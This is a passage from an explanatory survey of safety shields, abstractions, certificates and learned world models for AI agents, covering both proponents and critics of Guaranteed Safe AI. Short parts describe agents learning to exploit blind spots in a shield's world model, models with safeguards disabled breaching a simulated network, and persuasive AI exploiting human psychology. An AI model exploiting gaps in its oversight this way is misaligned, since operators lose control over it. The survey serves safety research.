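The theorem covers deterministic systems without control inputs. It also measures accuracy in every dimension and everywhere in the state space, whereas a shield needs accuracy only at the boundary between safe and lost states. The theorem therefore rules out a small grid that is accurate about everything, but a small grid may still be enough to answer one particular question. For systems that settle down by themselves, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer show that a modest number of nested shells around the resting point describes long paths well, in any number of dimensions.

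### What a better grid achieves

Brorholt and colleagues tested three cases. The most dramatic is the bouncing ball, whose grid shrank when energy replaced height. In the other two, a satellite avoids obstacles while orbiting a center, and a cart balances a pole. The last column of the table gives the size of each shield after they converted it into a decision tree, a compact series of yes-or-no questions about the state.

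| System | Variables in the grid | Cells | Time to compute | Tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | two position coordinates | 176,400 | 2 min 41 s | 4,913 |
| Satellite | angle, radius | 27,300 | 10 s | 544 |
| Bouncing ball | height, velocity | 520,000 | 19 min | 940 |
| Bouncing ball | energy, velocity | 650 | 1.3 s | 49 |
| Cart and pole | angle, angular velocity | 900 | 0.5 s | 99 |
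| Cart and pole | angle, adjusted angular velocity | 400 | 0.2 s | 32 |

For the cart and pole, they knew of no physical quantity that would help, so they looked for a transformation by experiment. They ran only three rounds of deletions on a coarse grid, fitted a cubic curve to the resulting rough boundaries, and measured angular velocity relative to that curve. This reduced the number of cells by about half. For the satellite and the ball, where they knew the physics, the reductions were by factors of 6 and 800.

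Every grid in the table covers only two variables. A four-variable grid with the same resolution as the ball's original grid would have 270 billion cells, and at the same speed per cell the computation would take about 19 years. Decision trees save memory on the device that runs the shield, but they don't shorten this computation, because the computer has to solve the game on the full grid before it can build the tree. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates both steps in a single tool. The tool approximates the arrows by simulation, so it can also miss one.

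A grid can also mix cell sizes, with small cells only near the boundary between safe and lost states. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) shows that a broad class of stable systems has accurate abstractions of this kind. They can be far smaller than uniform grids, but the exponent is only slightly lower. In a ten-dimensional space the boundary has nine dimensions, so covering it with fine cells takes on the order of $k^9$ cells, compared with $k^{10}$ for a uniform grid.

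### Splitting the world into parts

Larger reductions come from never building the joint model. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) studies a platoon of cars in which each car must stay less than 200 metres behind the one ahead without hitting it. A joint model of ten cars has 19 variables (ten speeds and nine gaps), but a single car's shield needs only three: its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

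With just three cars, the researchers stopped computing a joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they lowered the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the 200-metre maximum, they computed one car's shield in 6.5 seconds and gave a copy to each of the nine followers in a ten-car platoon.

Giving every car its own shield does not work without some agreement between them. A car cannot stop the one behind from ramming it, and in the model a collision brings both cars to an uncontrolled standstill, so the rammed car can no longer keep its distance from the car ahead. No shield can protect against this on its own. An assume-guarantee contract solves the problem by having each part guarantee something about its own behaviour on the assumption that certain other parts keep their guarantees.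 The rear car assumes nothing and guarantees not to hit the car ahead. That car may then assume that nobody will ram it, and so on up the line. The reasoning is not circular, because each car relies only on cars further back. The method does require manual work, as the researchers wrote the local guarantees themselves and call finding them "an art".

Separate shields can also block actions that are safe only if other agents act in certain ways. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. A joint shield allows the other three combinations. Separate shields that must guarantee safety whatever the other agent does allow each agent only 0. But if the second agent commits to 0, the first can safely choose 1. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lets agents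 rely on each other's commitments, even in a circle, by checking the whole set of commitments at once. The agents then learn which of the approved sets gives the team the highest reward. However, the check runs on a finite model of the entire environment combined with the commitments, so the method makes decentralised shields more permissive but doesn't shrink the model.

Physical systems whose parts affect each other only weakly are also well suited to being abstracted part by part. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) models the temperatures in a building room by room, for circular arrangements of six to fourteen rooms. The standard method, which builds one abstraction for the whole building, failed to converge beyond ten rooms. The room-by-room method's advantage grew with the number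 of rooms.

The method requires a form of stability. If two copies of the building start at different temperatures and receive the same heating, their temperatures must converge to within a bounded difference caused by noise. The abstraction then follows the real building to within an error bound that holds on average over the noise. Rooms meet this condition because the effect of a bad heating decision gradually fades. Computers usually don't, because if an agent deletes a file in one copy of a system and not in the other, the two copies will not converge by themselves.

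### Working on a piece at a time

A shield can also cover only the agent's surroundings and change as the agent moves. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a robot that sees obstacles only when it gets near them. Before the robot sets off, a computer solves one safety game for each possible obstacle. When the robot sees several obstacles at once, the shield keeps only the actions that are safe with respect to all of them, then repeatedly deletes states that have no actions left, until none remain. With 20 possible obstacles, this takes 20 games instead of about a million, one for each combination. Preparation took a few minutes. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield on the spot, and the robot never hit anything.

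To keep the robot safe between updates, the shield treats everything beyond the range of its sensors as unsafe. The robot can still explore, because it can always stay in the area it has seen until it sees more. An agent that sends messages does not approach the unknown gradually. A shield that treated everything unobserved as unsafe would prevent the agent from writing to strangers.

Some shields instead look ahead a fixed number of steps from the current state. Corsi and colleagues point out that the guarantee of such shields ends at that horizon. Looking further ahead also takes much more computation. With three actions and three possible outcomes for each, there are $9^{10}$ paths of ten steps, about 3.5 billion, although many of them may lead to the same states. Other methods build the game graph bit by bit and stop once they have found a controller that meets the requirements. *Graph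 Contextual Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Directed Controller Synthesis* (2025) develops this approach further. It can show whether the agent can stay safe, but a single safe controller makes a poor shield because it would block every action it wouldn't choose itself, including safe ones.

Symbolic methods handle many states at once without listing them. A binary decision diagram represents a set of states as a network of yes-or-no questions with shared branches. For example, "an even number of the hundred files has changed" is true of half the $10^{30}$ states, but its diagram needs only about 200 questions because the only thing to track is whether the count so far is odd or even. Corsi and colleagues used such diagrams for their shields. But many sets have no compact diagram. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) report in *Neural Model Checking* that the diagrams work poorly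 for circuits that do complex arithmetic. The methods that replaced them rely on solvers, which are programs that search for values satisfying a logical formula. Even these can take days on a small circuit module or never finish. Engineers then often check only a limited number of steps, with no guarantee beyond them.

Another shortcut is to have a neural network compress a camera image with millions of pixel values into a handful of numbers, called a latent state, and lay the grid over those. Control engineers have long done something similar with reduced-order models, which have fewer variables than the original system and come with a bound on how far the two can diverge. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) explains that for random systems even that bound holds only with a certain probability. A learned latent state has no bound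 unless someone proves one. The network may map two situations to the same numbers even though they differ in a detail that matters for safety, which would make the abstraction unsound.

### Certificates instead of lists

Sometimes a formula can replace the list of states. In the car example, a state with gap $g$ and speed $v$ is in the winning region exactly when

$$g > \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is the distance the car covers while braking to a stop. To prove that a car satisfying the formula can always stay safe, it is enough to check one step. A moving car that brakes lowers its speed to $v-1$ and its gap to $g-(v-1)$, and

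$$g-(v-1) > \frac{(v-1)(v-2)}{2} \iff g > \frac{v(v-1)}{2},$$

so the formula still holds after braking. A stationary car can simply stay where it is. The same algebra covers a thousand speeds and a million gaps. Ten cars on separate roads need ten copies of the formula instead of a list of two trillion winning joint states.

The formula is a certificate that is easy to check once found. For complicated systems, researchers can train a neural network to serve as the formula. Giacobbe and colleagues did this for circuits, such as a controller that fills a buffer with seven packets, empties it and starts again. To prove that the buffer always fills again, the network assigns each state a number that must fall at every clock tick until the buffer is full. The number is 14 just after the buffer starts to empty and 1 when it is full again. A whole number cannot keep falling forever without dropping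 below zero, so the buffer must eventually fill.

The network learns these numbers from random runs of the circuit. A solver then searches all possible states for one in which the number fails to fall. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and the network is retrained. If it proves there is none, the property holds for runs of any length. Using a network with only 13 neurons in its hidden layers, the method completed 180 of 194 tasks within five hours each, while the best commercial tool completed 156 and the best academic one 117. It failed on all ten versions of a display controller because training got stuck. Checking took longer than training on 97% of the tasks, so the solver is the bottleneck. Its search can take exponential time in the worst case.

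Giacobbe and colleagues verified finished designs, whereas a shield has to leave the agent a choice of actions. The equivalent for a shield is a control barrier certificate, a function that marks out a region with no bad states. Every state in the region has at least one action that keeps the system inside, and the shield allows exactly those actions. According to Samari and colleagues, such certificates avoid the grid and the exponential computation it requires, but failing to find one doesn't show whether the system is safe. The region may also be much smaller than the true winning region, in which case the shield blocks many safe actions.

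*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that there is still an "acute need for scalable solutions" for computer-controlled physical systems. One method it describes omits the solver and evaluates the certificate using the samples it was trained on. This scales better but provides a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

Contracts and certificates can work together. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, describe each part of a system by its state $s$, the input $i$ it receives, the next state $u(s,i)$ and the output $v(s)$ that other parts can observe. A part has a certificate when

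$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s)).$$

If a part is in a safe state ($\varphi$) and its input meets its assumption ($\alpha$), it will be safe at the next step, and while it is safe, its output meets its guarantee ($\gamma$). The wiring check must then show that the guarantees of all the parts, plus any assumption about the outside world, imply each part's assumption. If every part is safe now, then every guarantee holds, so every assumption holds, and every part is safe at the next step. The number of proofs grows with the number of parts and connections, not the number of joint states. Capucci and Myers extend the scheme to Lyapunov functions, which certify that a continuous system settles down, but leave practical software to future work.

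### Whether an open-ended world comes apart

These results may not carry over to general-purpose agents, because each remedy exploits some special structure and the problem is exponential in general. For safety games described by variables, there are cases in which every possible algorithm takes exponential time, and better AI cannot change that. Cars in a line and rooms in a building are far from the worst case because each car or room directly affects only a few others. An office assistant with access to email, files and a company's bank account, however, can combine any of them with any other.

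*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. Its smallest example has two capabilities that are harmless alone but together make a forbidden outcome reachable. Reading a confidential file and sending an email are such a pair. The paper concludes that any architecture that relies solely on guarantees for individual components is "structurally incomplete".

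This does not rule out contracts, because a contract can specify how the parts may interact. For example, it can forbid an agent that has read the file from sending email afterwards. But someone has to anticipate each such interaction, and an agent with 1,000 tools has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples to consider.

The best reply from proponents is that a gatekeeper needs to model only what bears on the specification. In the cart and pole example, the specification limits the angle of the pole. How the angle changes depends on the angular velocity, and how the angular velocity changes depends on the angle, the angular velocity itself and the push on the cart. The cart's position and velocity affect neither, so the shield can ignore these two of the four variables without losing anything. In any model, the designer can start with the variables that the specification mentions, add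 whatever influences them, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.

How much the abstraction must track depends on the specification. For "never change the payroll file", it needs to track only one of the hundred files, and the $2^{99}$ combinations of the other files' states do not matter. For "the program still passes its tests", it may need to track the contents of every file. For "nobody loses money because of an email", it must track what the recipients believe, what they do next and whom they tell.

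A designer can shorten the list and keep the abstraction sound by letting the opponent in the safety game control everything left out. The shield for the delivery drone treated the second drone this way, which worked because the second drone could do nothing worse than fly somewhere nearby. But if the opponent can choose any reaction to an email, at least one reaction to each email leads to a loss, so the shield blocks every email. To let the harmless ones through, the designer has to model which reactions are possible, which is the knowledge the designer had hoped to leave out. So a very general agent can have a small shield, as the proponents claim, but only if the specification concerns a few things that the rest of the world affects in limited ways.

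### What cheaper proofs leave to be done

Proponents can also point to AI's improved ability to find proofs. In the benchmark that ARIA cites, off-the-shelf language models already write programs with checked proofs for most of the Dafny tasks. Ammann's version of Dalrymple's thesis relies on this kind of ability to carry out the demanding search for certificates.

A reasonably short certificate, where one exists, could remove the obstacle of state explosion. The lower bound of Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer applies to abstractions made of finitely many cells, and a certificate needs no cells. But a short certificate may not exist, because a winning region can be so irregular that no description is much shorter than the full list. A shield can use a certificate that took a week to find, since at runtime it only has to put the current state into the formula. A runtime gatekeeper that needs a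 new certificate for every action cannot wait that long.

AI can also help build the abstraction. *NeuroAbs* (2026) gives eight examples to a small language model, GPT-4o mini, which then suggests simpler versions of statements in a circuit's code. A solver checks that each simpler version includes every behaviour of the original, so the abstraction stays sound even if the language model makes a bad suggestion.

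This check is possible because the circuit's code completely describes what the circuit is supposed to do. The nearest equivalent for a power grid is engineers' equations, which are good but incomplete. Nothing comparable exists for the people who receive an agent's emails. A solver or an AI prover can show that a small model is sound relative to a more detailed one, but not that the detailed one is true of the world. For example, the proof of the car's formula would still be valid on ice, even though the car would hit the wall.

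More efficient proof search therefore moves much of the difficulty to the models and specifications. As proof search scales up, Ammann writes, the things people have to trust concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme's money goes to tools that help people audit them, but the assumptions may also become harder to audit. When enumeration limited a shield's model to a few variables, an engineer could inspect each one. A prover that can handle ten thousand variables lets designers rely on thousands of assumptions about how those variables affect one another, and many of those assumptions will have to come from data.

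## Whether a learned world model can carry a safety guarantee

An engineer who writes equations for a car can list what the equations leave out, but nobody has such a list for a model fitted to data, because it leaves out whatever the data didn't show. A shield built on a learned model still comes with a proof, but the proof applies only to the model, so its value depends on what anyone can establish about the model's errors.

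### What must hold for a proof to transfer

Two approximations separate the world from a shield built on data. A learning algorithm fits a model to observations, and the designer then simplifies that model into a finite abstraction. The shield's proof concerns only the abstraction. Dalrymple and colleagues define when a simplification is sound, so that a proof survives it. Write $f(x)$ for the states that may follow state $x$ in the original, $a(x)$ for the abstract states that stand for $x$, and $g$ for the moves of the abstraction. Their definition includes probabilities, but without them it comes down to

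$$a(f(x)) \subseteq g(a(x)) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The abstraction must allow every move the original can make. For example, a car that brakes at gap 4 and speed 2 ends up at gap 3 and speed 1. On the coarse grid, which groups gaps in pairs, braking from "gap 3–4, speed 2" may lead to "gap 1–2, speed 1" or "gap 3–4, speed 1". The second cell contains the car's actual new state, so the condition holds for this move.

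A shield built from data needs this condition twice, between the model and its abstraction and between the world and the model. If it holds in both places, whatever is safe in the abstraction is safe in the world. Mathematics can settle the relation between model and abstraction. The relation between world and model requires

$$\mathrm{Post}_{\text{world}}(s,u) \subseteq \mathrm{Post}_{\text{model}}(s,u)$$

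for every state $s$ that the agent may reach and every action $u$ that the shield allows there. No proof can establish this by itself, because the proof would need a complete description of the left-hand side, and any such description is another model.

The guarantee requires the model to include every outcome that can really occur, so a model that predicts the next state correctly 999 times in 1,000 fails because of the remaining case. A model in which anything may follow any action meets the requirement, but a shield built on it would block everything. The difficulty is finding a model that includes every real outcome and rules out enough others to let the agent work.

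Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no world model, and level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data. At level 2, a learned system produces explicit causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models they already have, such as those in the scientific literature. At level 3, experts have fully audited the models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. At level 5, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars in known or controllable surroundings. For systems that deal with human users, the economy or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues think that writing a model by hand may be impossible and that machine learning will have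 to supply it.

### From data to a shield

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, carried out every step from data to shield. Their systems have a continuous state $x$, a finite list of actions and an unknown function $f$ that determines the next state:

$$x' = f(x,u) + v.$$

The random noise $v$ has a known maximum size. Without this limit, the noise would eventually push the system out of any bounded region, and no shield could keep the system safe forever.

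The data are independent samples, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Reed and Lahijanian fit these samples with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the result at a new point from similar points in the data. Each prediction comes with a standard deviation, which is larger where data are sparse. In a combination called deep kernel learning, a neural network first transforms the inputs to improve the measure of similarity between points.

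The standard deviation is only the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, so the researchers use a theorem that turns it into an error bound. For each component of the state, the prediction $\mu(x)$ satisfies

$$|\mu(x) - f(x,u)| \;\le\; \sigma(x)\sqrt{B^2-\gamma} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\lambda_x}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation at $x$, $\gamma$ is computed from the data, and $\lambda_x$ reflects the noise in the observations. The remaining number, $B$, limits how irregular the unknown function can be, and it is an assumption. Data can reveal that a proposed $B$ is too small, but no finite dataset can show that it is large enough, because the function might have a sharp spike between two observations.

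The next step is to lay a grid over the state space and calculate, for each cell and action, a range for the probability of landing in each other cell. Suppose the state is a single number, the cells have width 1, and the model predicts that braking from a certain cell leads somewhere between 2.3 and 2.7, noise included. If the error is at most 0.2 with 99% probability, the true result is between 2.1 and 2.9 with at least that probability. The system therefore lands in the cell from 2 to 3 with probability at least 0.99, and in any other cell with probability at most 0.01. If the error can be as large as 0.4, the result may be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.1, which overlaps both neighbouring cells. In the simplest version of the calculation, each of these three cells then gets a probability range of 0 to 1. A less accurate model gives wider ranges, which make the shield more cautious.

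The result is an interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. As in the safety game, an imaginary opponent chooses the worst probabilities within the ranges. For every cell, the algorithm computes the highest probability of a violation, assuming that the agent also takes the riskiest allowed actions. It removes every action whose risk reaches the tolerated level, 5% in the experiments, then repeats the calculation with the remaining actions until nothing changes. Because the calculation assumes the worst allowed behavior from the agent, many small risks cannot add up to more than 5%, which could happen with the shields of Jansen and colleagues. If no action in a cell is safe enough, the shield keeps the least risky one, and the computed risk shows that the cell is unverified.

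Reed and Lahijanian prove that the bound also holds for the real system from every state in a verified cell. The proof relies on the assumptions about $B$ and the noise, and it treats the possibility that the data produced a wrong model as a new risk at each step. In practice, if the model is wrong about a cell, it is wrong every time the system visits that cell, and in every machine with the same shield.

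The method was first tested on a system with two variables, with 1,000 data points for each action to learn from. In the most complicated version, an agent had to avoid obstacles while travelling between a reward zone in a wet area and a charging station. After getting wet, it could not enter the charging station until it had visited a drying area or three time steps had passed. Building the abstraction took 16 minutes, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shielded system never violated the specification in a million runs of 1,000 steps each from random starting points.

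The harder test was an Earth-observing satellite with 35 actions, such as pointing at the sun, sending data to the ground or photographing one of 32 targets. A flight-approved simulator supplied 125,000 data points for each action. The real dynamics involve thousands of variables, but the model kept six, including battery power, the speed of the reaction wheels that turn the satellite, and the pointing error relative to the sun. Building an abstraction with 51,450 states took 17 hours, and computing the shield took less than five minutes. The specification required the satellite to keep its power above 20% and its wheels below a speed limit for the next two one-minute time steps. The shield could guarantee this in 59.6% of the abstract states, and in 20.4% no action could guarantee it.

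Reed and Lahijanian then simulated 1,000 satellites that chose actions at random for ten orbits, or roughly 15 hours. Every unshielded satellite failed well before the end, usually for lack of power, and every shielded one survived. The shield did far better than its guarantee, which allowed a 5% risk in every two-minute period. At that level of risk, a satellite would have almost no chance of surviving 15 hours, so the guarantee does not explain the shield's success. The test also used the simulator that had produced the training data, so it could not reveal any difference between the simulator and space.

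When the researchers asked for a shield that keeps the satellite safe for all time, the algorithm found no safe action anywhere. They suspect that the six variables omit important information. The normalised wheel speeds, for example, do not show which way a wheel is turning. Adding variables might restore this information but would also multiply the number of cells.

### Learning the model while acting

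The satellite's data came from a simulator, where failures did no harm. An agent without a simulator has to learn from its own actions, and its shield must work before the model is complete. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts with no model and rebuilds the shield regularly as the agent learns.

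Their algorithm stores every sequence of actions and results as a branch of a tree, then merges points on the tree that appear to behave alike. Merging produces a finite machine much smaller than the full history and lets the shield generalise. If driving forward from one position led to a crash, and another position has looked the same so far, the shield can block driving forward there too, before the agent has tried it. Merging too readily would block harmless actions, so the algorithm merges two points only if they share a sufficiently long sequence of actions and results.

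They prove that if the learned machine $M'$ abstracts the real system $M$, an agent that obeys the shield computed from $M'$ never violates the specification in $M$, whatever the environment does. $M'$ abstracts $M$ if every sequence of moves possible in $M$ is also possible in $M'$ and leads to the same observed result. The theorem covers systems whose behaviour is fixed once the agent and the environment have both moved.

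The theorem assumes a correct abstraction, so its guarantee does not apply until the data are rich enough to produce one. The learning algorithm is certain to succeed once the data contain a "characteristic set", a collection of sequences sufficient to tell the system's states apart. The shield may prevent the agent from collecting some of these sequences. Waga and colleagues argue that sequences of allowed actions are enough, and that the agent will eventually collect them if it explores every allowed action and each episode is long enough to reach every state. Their method therefore assures safety only "in the limit", and the agent cannot tell when it has reached that point.

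Until then, the shield treats an untried action as safe wherever the learned machine makes no prediction about it, much as the basic safety game counts a departure from the model as a win. As a result, the shield reduced violations during training in the experiments but did not eliminate them. In a grid world where a robot had to avoid the walls and another robot, the dynamic shield lowered the average number of training episodes with a violation from 6,996 to 5,623. On a racing track, the reduction was 77%. The effect on the finished controllers varied. The share of test episodes without a violation rose from 57% to 100% for a simulated taxi, but fell from 80% to 73% in the grid world, probably because the shield had also blocked useful exploration.

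Reed and Lahijanian made the opposite choice. Where their model has too little data, the ranges widen and the shield blocks more actions. That protects the agent from gaps in the model, but it can leave the agent with no permitted action, as it did for the satellite that had to stay safe forever. The optimistic approach of Waga and colleagues keeps the agent active and lets accidents happen so that the shield can learn from them. This is suitable for a game or a robot that is cheap to repair, but not for a power grid.

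### How small errors add up

Even a good model is occasionally wrong, and a long task gives it many opportunities. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation. Suppose a proof shows that a policy is safe for $n$ steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $e$ at each step. Then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-e)^n.$$

| Chance of a model error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
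|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | practically 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

These are lower bounds, because a model error does not always lead to harm. But they depend on the chance of an error staying below $e$ whatever has happened so far. If $e$ is only an average over many runs, errors may become more likely after certain events, and the most one can guarantee is $1 - ne$, which is zero for $e = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps.

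Measuring such small error rates takes a lot of data. If a model makes no mistakes in $N$ independent trials, one can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about $3/N$. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without an error. Dalrymple's example specification requires the probability of harm to be below 1 in 10,000. Meeting that limit over a task of 1,000 steps would require an error rate of about one in ten million per step, which would take about 30 million trials without an error to show.

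All of this assumes that the agent will encounter the same mix of situations as the data contains. Suppose the data contains 10,000 equally common situations and the model is wrong about ten of them, an error rate of 0.001. An agent that has a reason to seek out those ten situations will face an error rate close to 1.

A shield can lead an agent to exploit errors in the world model. Suppose an agent gets more reward by taking dangerous shortcuts. The shield blocks every shortcut that the model recognises as dangerous, so the only ones left are those the model gets wrong. Reinforcement learning then rewards the agent for finding them, even if the agent does not know that there is a shield. A more capable agent searches more widely, so a model that is adequate for a weak agent may be unsafe for a stronger one. In a December 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), two OpenAI models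 with their cyber safeguards disabled broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they found attack paths that the network's designers had not intentionally placed there.

The world may also change in response to the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A failure rate measured in the first year would then underestimate the rate in the fifth. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that designers should assume the use of powerful AI will create situations the data do not cover.

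An error bound that holds everywhere, like the one Reed and Lahijanian use, does not depend on which states the agent visits, so it is much better suited to an agent that searches for weaknesses. But it assumes that the unknown function is smooth enough for nearby points to behave alike. That assumption fits a satellite's power level, which changes smoothly, but not a computer program, where changing a single character can alter everything it does.

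### Skeptics and proponents

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody will soon be able to turn the relevant parts of the world into such a system. One of his examples is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the design of a computer that guided the landing was free of certain bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

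Biology looks harder still. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. Simulating the body would also require knowing its state at the start, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing what the proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

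Part of this criticism is aimed at a stronger claim than most proponents defend. Dickson also responds to Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who wrote of systems that provably cannot do harm. Martinez Suñe replied that the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues does not require a failure rate of zero and that its specifications may contain probabilities. The correction is fair, but a small probability of failure also places heavy demands on the model, as the calculation with 30 million trials shows.

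The demand for precise simulation is also too strong. A sound abstraction can be crude, as long as it includes what really happens. The car's shield does not need a molecular model of brake wear, only a reliable lower bound on how much braking reduces the speed. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can find bounds for viruses, markets or people that are both reliable and tight enough to be useful. A commenter on Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that such "non-vacuous" approximations are feasible "risible". The essay names Dickson's article and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the two most substantive critiques Ammann knows of.

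Replying to Dickson in the discussion below *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agrees that nobody can verify arbitrary software, but says that engineers can design systems to be provably safe. He adds that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that the models of each engineering discipline could be based on it. Another commenter objects that engineers usually connect levels of description by measuring, and that nobody has derived the freezing of water from the fundamental laws alone. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect immense computational difficulties with models derived from physics, and suggest building them from modules, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

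Design helps only with the parts of the world that engineers control. A third commenter imagined trying to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The programmer can prove many things about the program itself, but this proof would also need the code of every server the program might contact, including undiscovered bugs. Omohundro replied to a related question that he focuses on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. That goal is more tractable because the owner of the infrastructure can rebuild it. A gatekeeper for an agent that acts on other people's systems cannot rely on rebuilding them all.

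Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex partly by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier then takes into account. The satellite's interval MDP does this, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. However, the uncertainty estimate must also be justified. Reed and Lahijanian's ranges are only as reliable as the assumed value of $B$, and they do not account for effects that nobody anticipated.

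Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, since such a model would itself be a general artificial intelligence. They suggest treating people as nondeterministic, so that a person, like the opponent in the safety game, may make any move on a list. This is sound if the list is complete, but the longer the list, the fewer actions the shield can allow.

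A car passing a pedestrian shows how quickly the cost rises. The pedestrian stands one metre from the lane and may step into it at any moment. The car can brake immediately at 8 metres per second squared. To be safe, the car must at every moment either be able to stop before reaching the pedestrian or be certain to pass before the pedestrian can get into the lane. If the pedestrian moves at up to $u$ metres per second, reaching the lane takes at least $1/u$ seconds, in which a car with speed $v$ travels $v/u$ metres. Its braking distance is $v^2/16$. No dangerous gap remains between the two distances if

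$$\frac{v^2}{16} \le \frac{v}{u}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad v \le \frac{16}{u}.$$

| What the model allows the pedestrian to do | Highest safe speed of the car |
|---|---|
| Walk briskly, 2 m/s | 29 km/h |
| Run, 5 m/s | 12 km/h |
| Sprint, 10 m/s | 6 km/h |
| Appear in the lane at any moment | 0 km/h |

The calculation ignores the car's length, and including it would make the limits stricter. A driver who passes a pedestrian at 50 km/h assumes the pedestrian will act sensibly, and a shield that permits the same speed rests on the same assumption. Without that assumption, the car can still move because physics limits how fast people run, but nothing comparable limits how people may react to an email.

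The problem is worse for AI that is good at influencing people. In a passage that one commenter quotes from *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann writes that the approach is meant for AI systems that may no longer be safe to interact with directly, because they may be able to model and exploit human psychology. The commenter asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. It would have to include almost anything a person can do, since a very persuasive AI might talk them into it. Restricting how the AI talks to people is more practical and simplifies the shield's model, but it gives up much of the agent's usefulness.

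Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method rests on assumptions, which a world model makes explicit. They extend this argument to say that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. This is right for guarantees that cover everything an AI's actions may cause, but some safety methods need to assume less than others. An operator who never gives an agent the password to the company's bank account reduces the risk of theft without having to predict what the agent would do with it. Assumptions are also explicit only if people can read them. A black-box simulator contains just as many assumptions as a set of equations, but they are spread over millions of learned numbers.

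The last reply is that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can do that, Dalrymple and colleagues reason, the world must be predictable enough for accurate models to exist. This argument has some force against the claim that chaos makes prediction impossible in principle, but it does not show that a verifier could have the model it needs. An AI with a harmful plan needs to predict only what happens along its chosen path, and it can correct the plan whenever something unexpected happens. A verifier, however, has to cover every path the shield would allow. Harm also doesn't require a reliable plan, since an agent that misunderstands what a command does can delete a database by accident.

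### A bound over many possible models

If no single world model can be fully trusted, a safeguard can use many. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study how to bound the probability of harm across a set of candidate models, assuming one of them is correct but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the correct model. Using the highest harm estimate from any model would never underestimate the danger, but one implausible model could then block every action. The researchers therefore use the highest estimate among the models that are still reasonably plausible.

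Plausibility comes from Bayes' rule. Each theory $\tau$ starts with a prior probability, and the data $D$ raise or lower it to a posterior probability $P(\tau \mid D)$. In the simplest case, the observations are independent samples from an unchanging source. The safeguard then picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ that has the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm,

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_{\tau}\; P(\tau \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D),$$

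where $x$ is the situation together with the proposed action. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the harm predicted by $\tilde\tau$ is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough.

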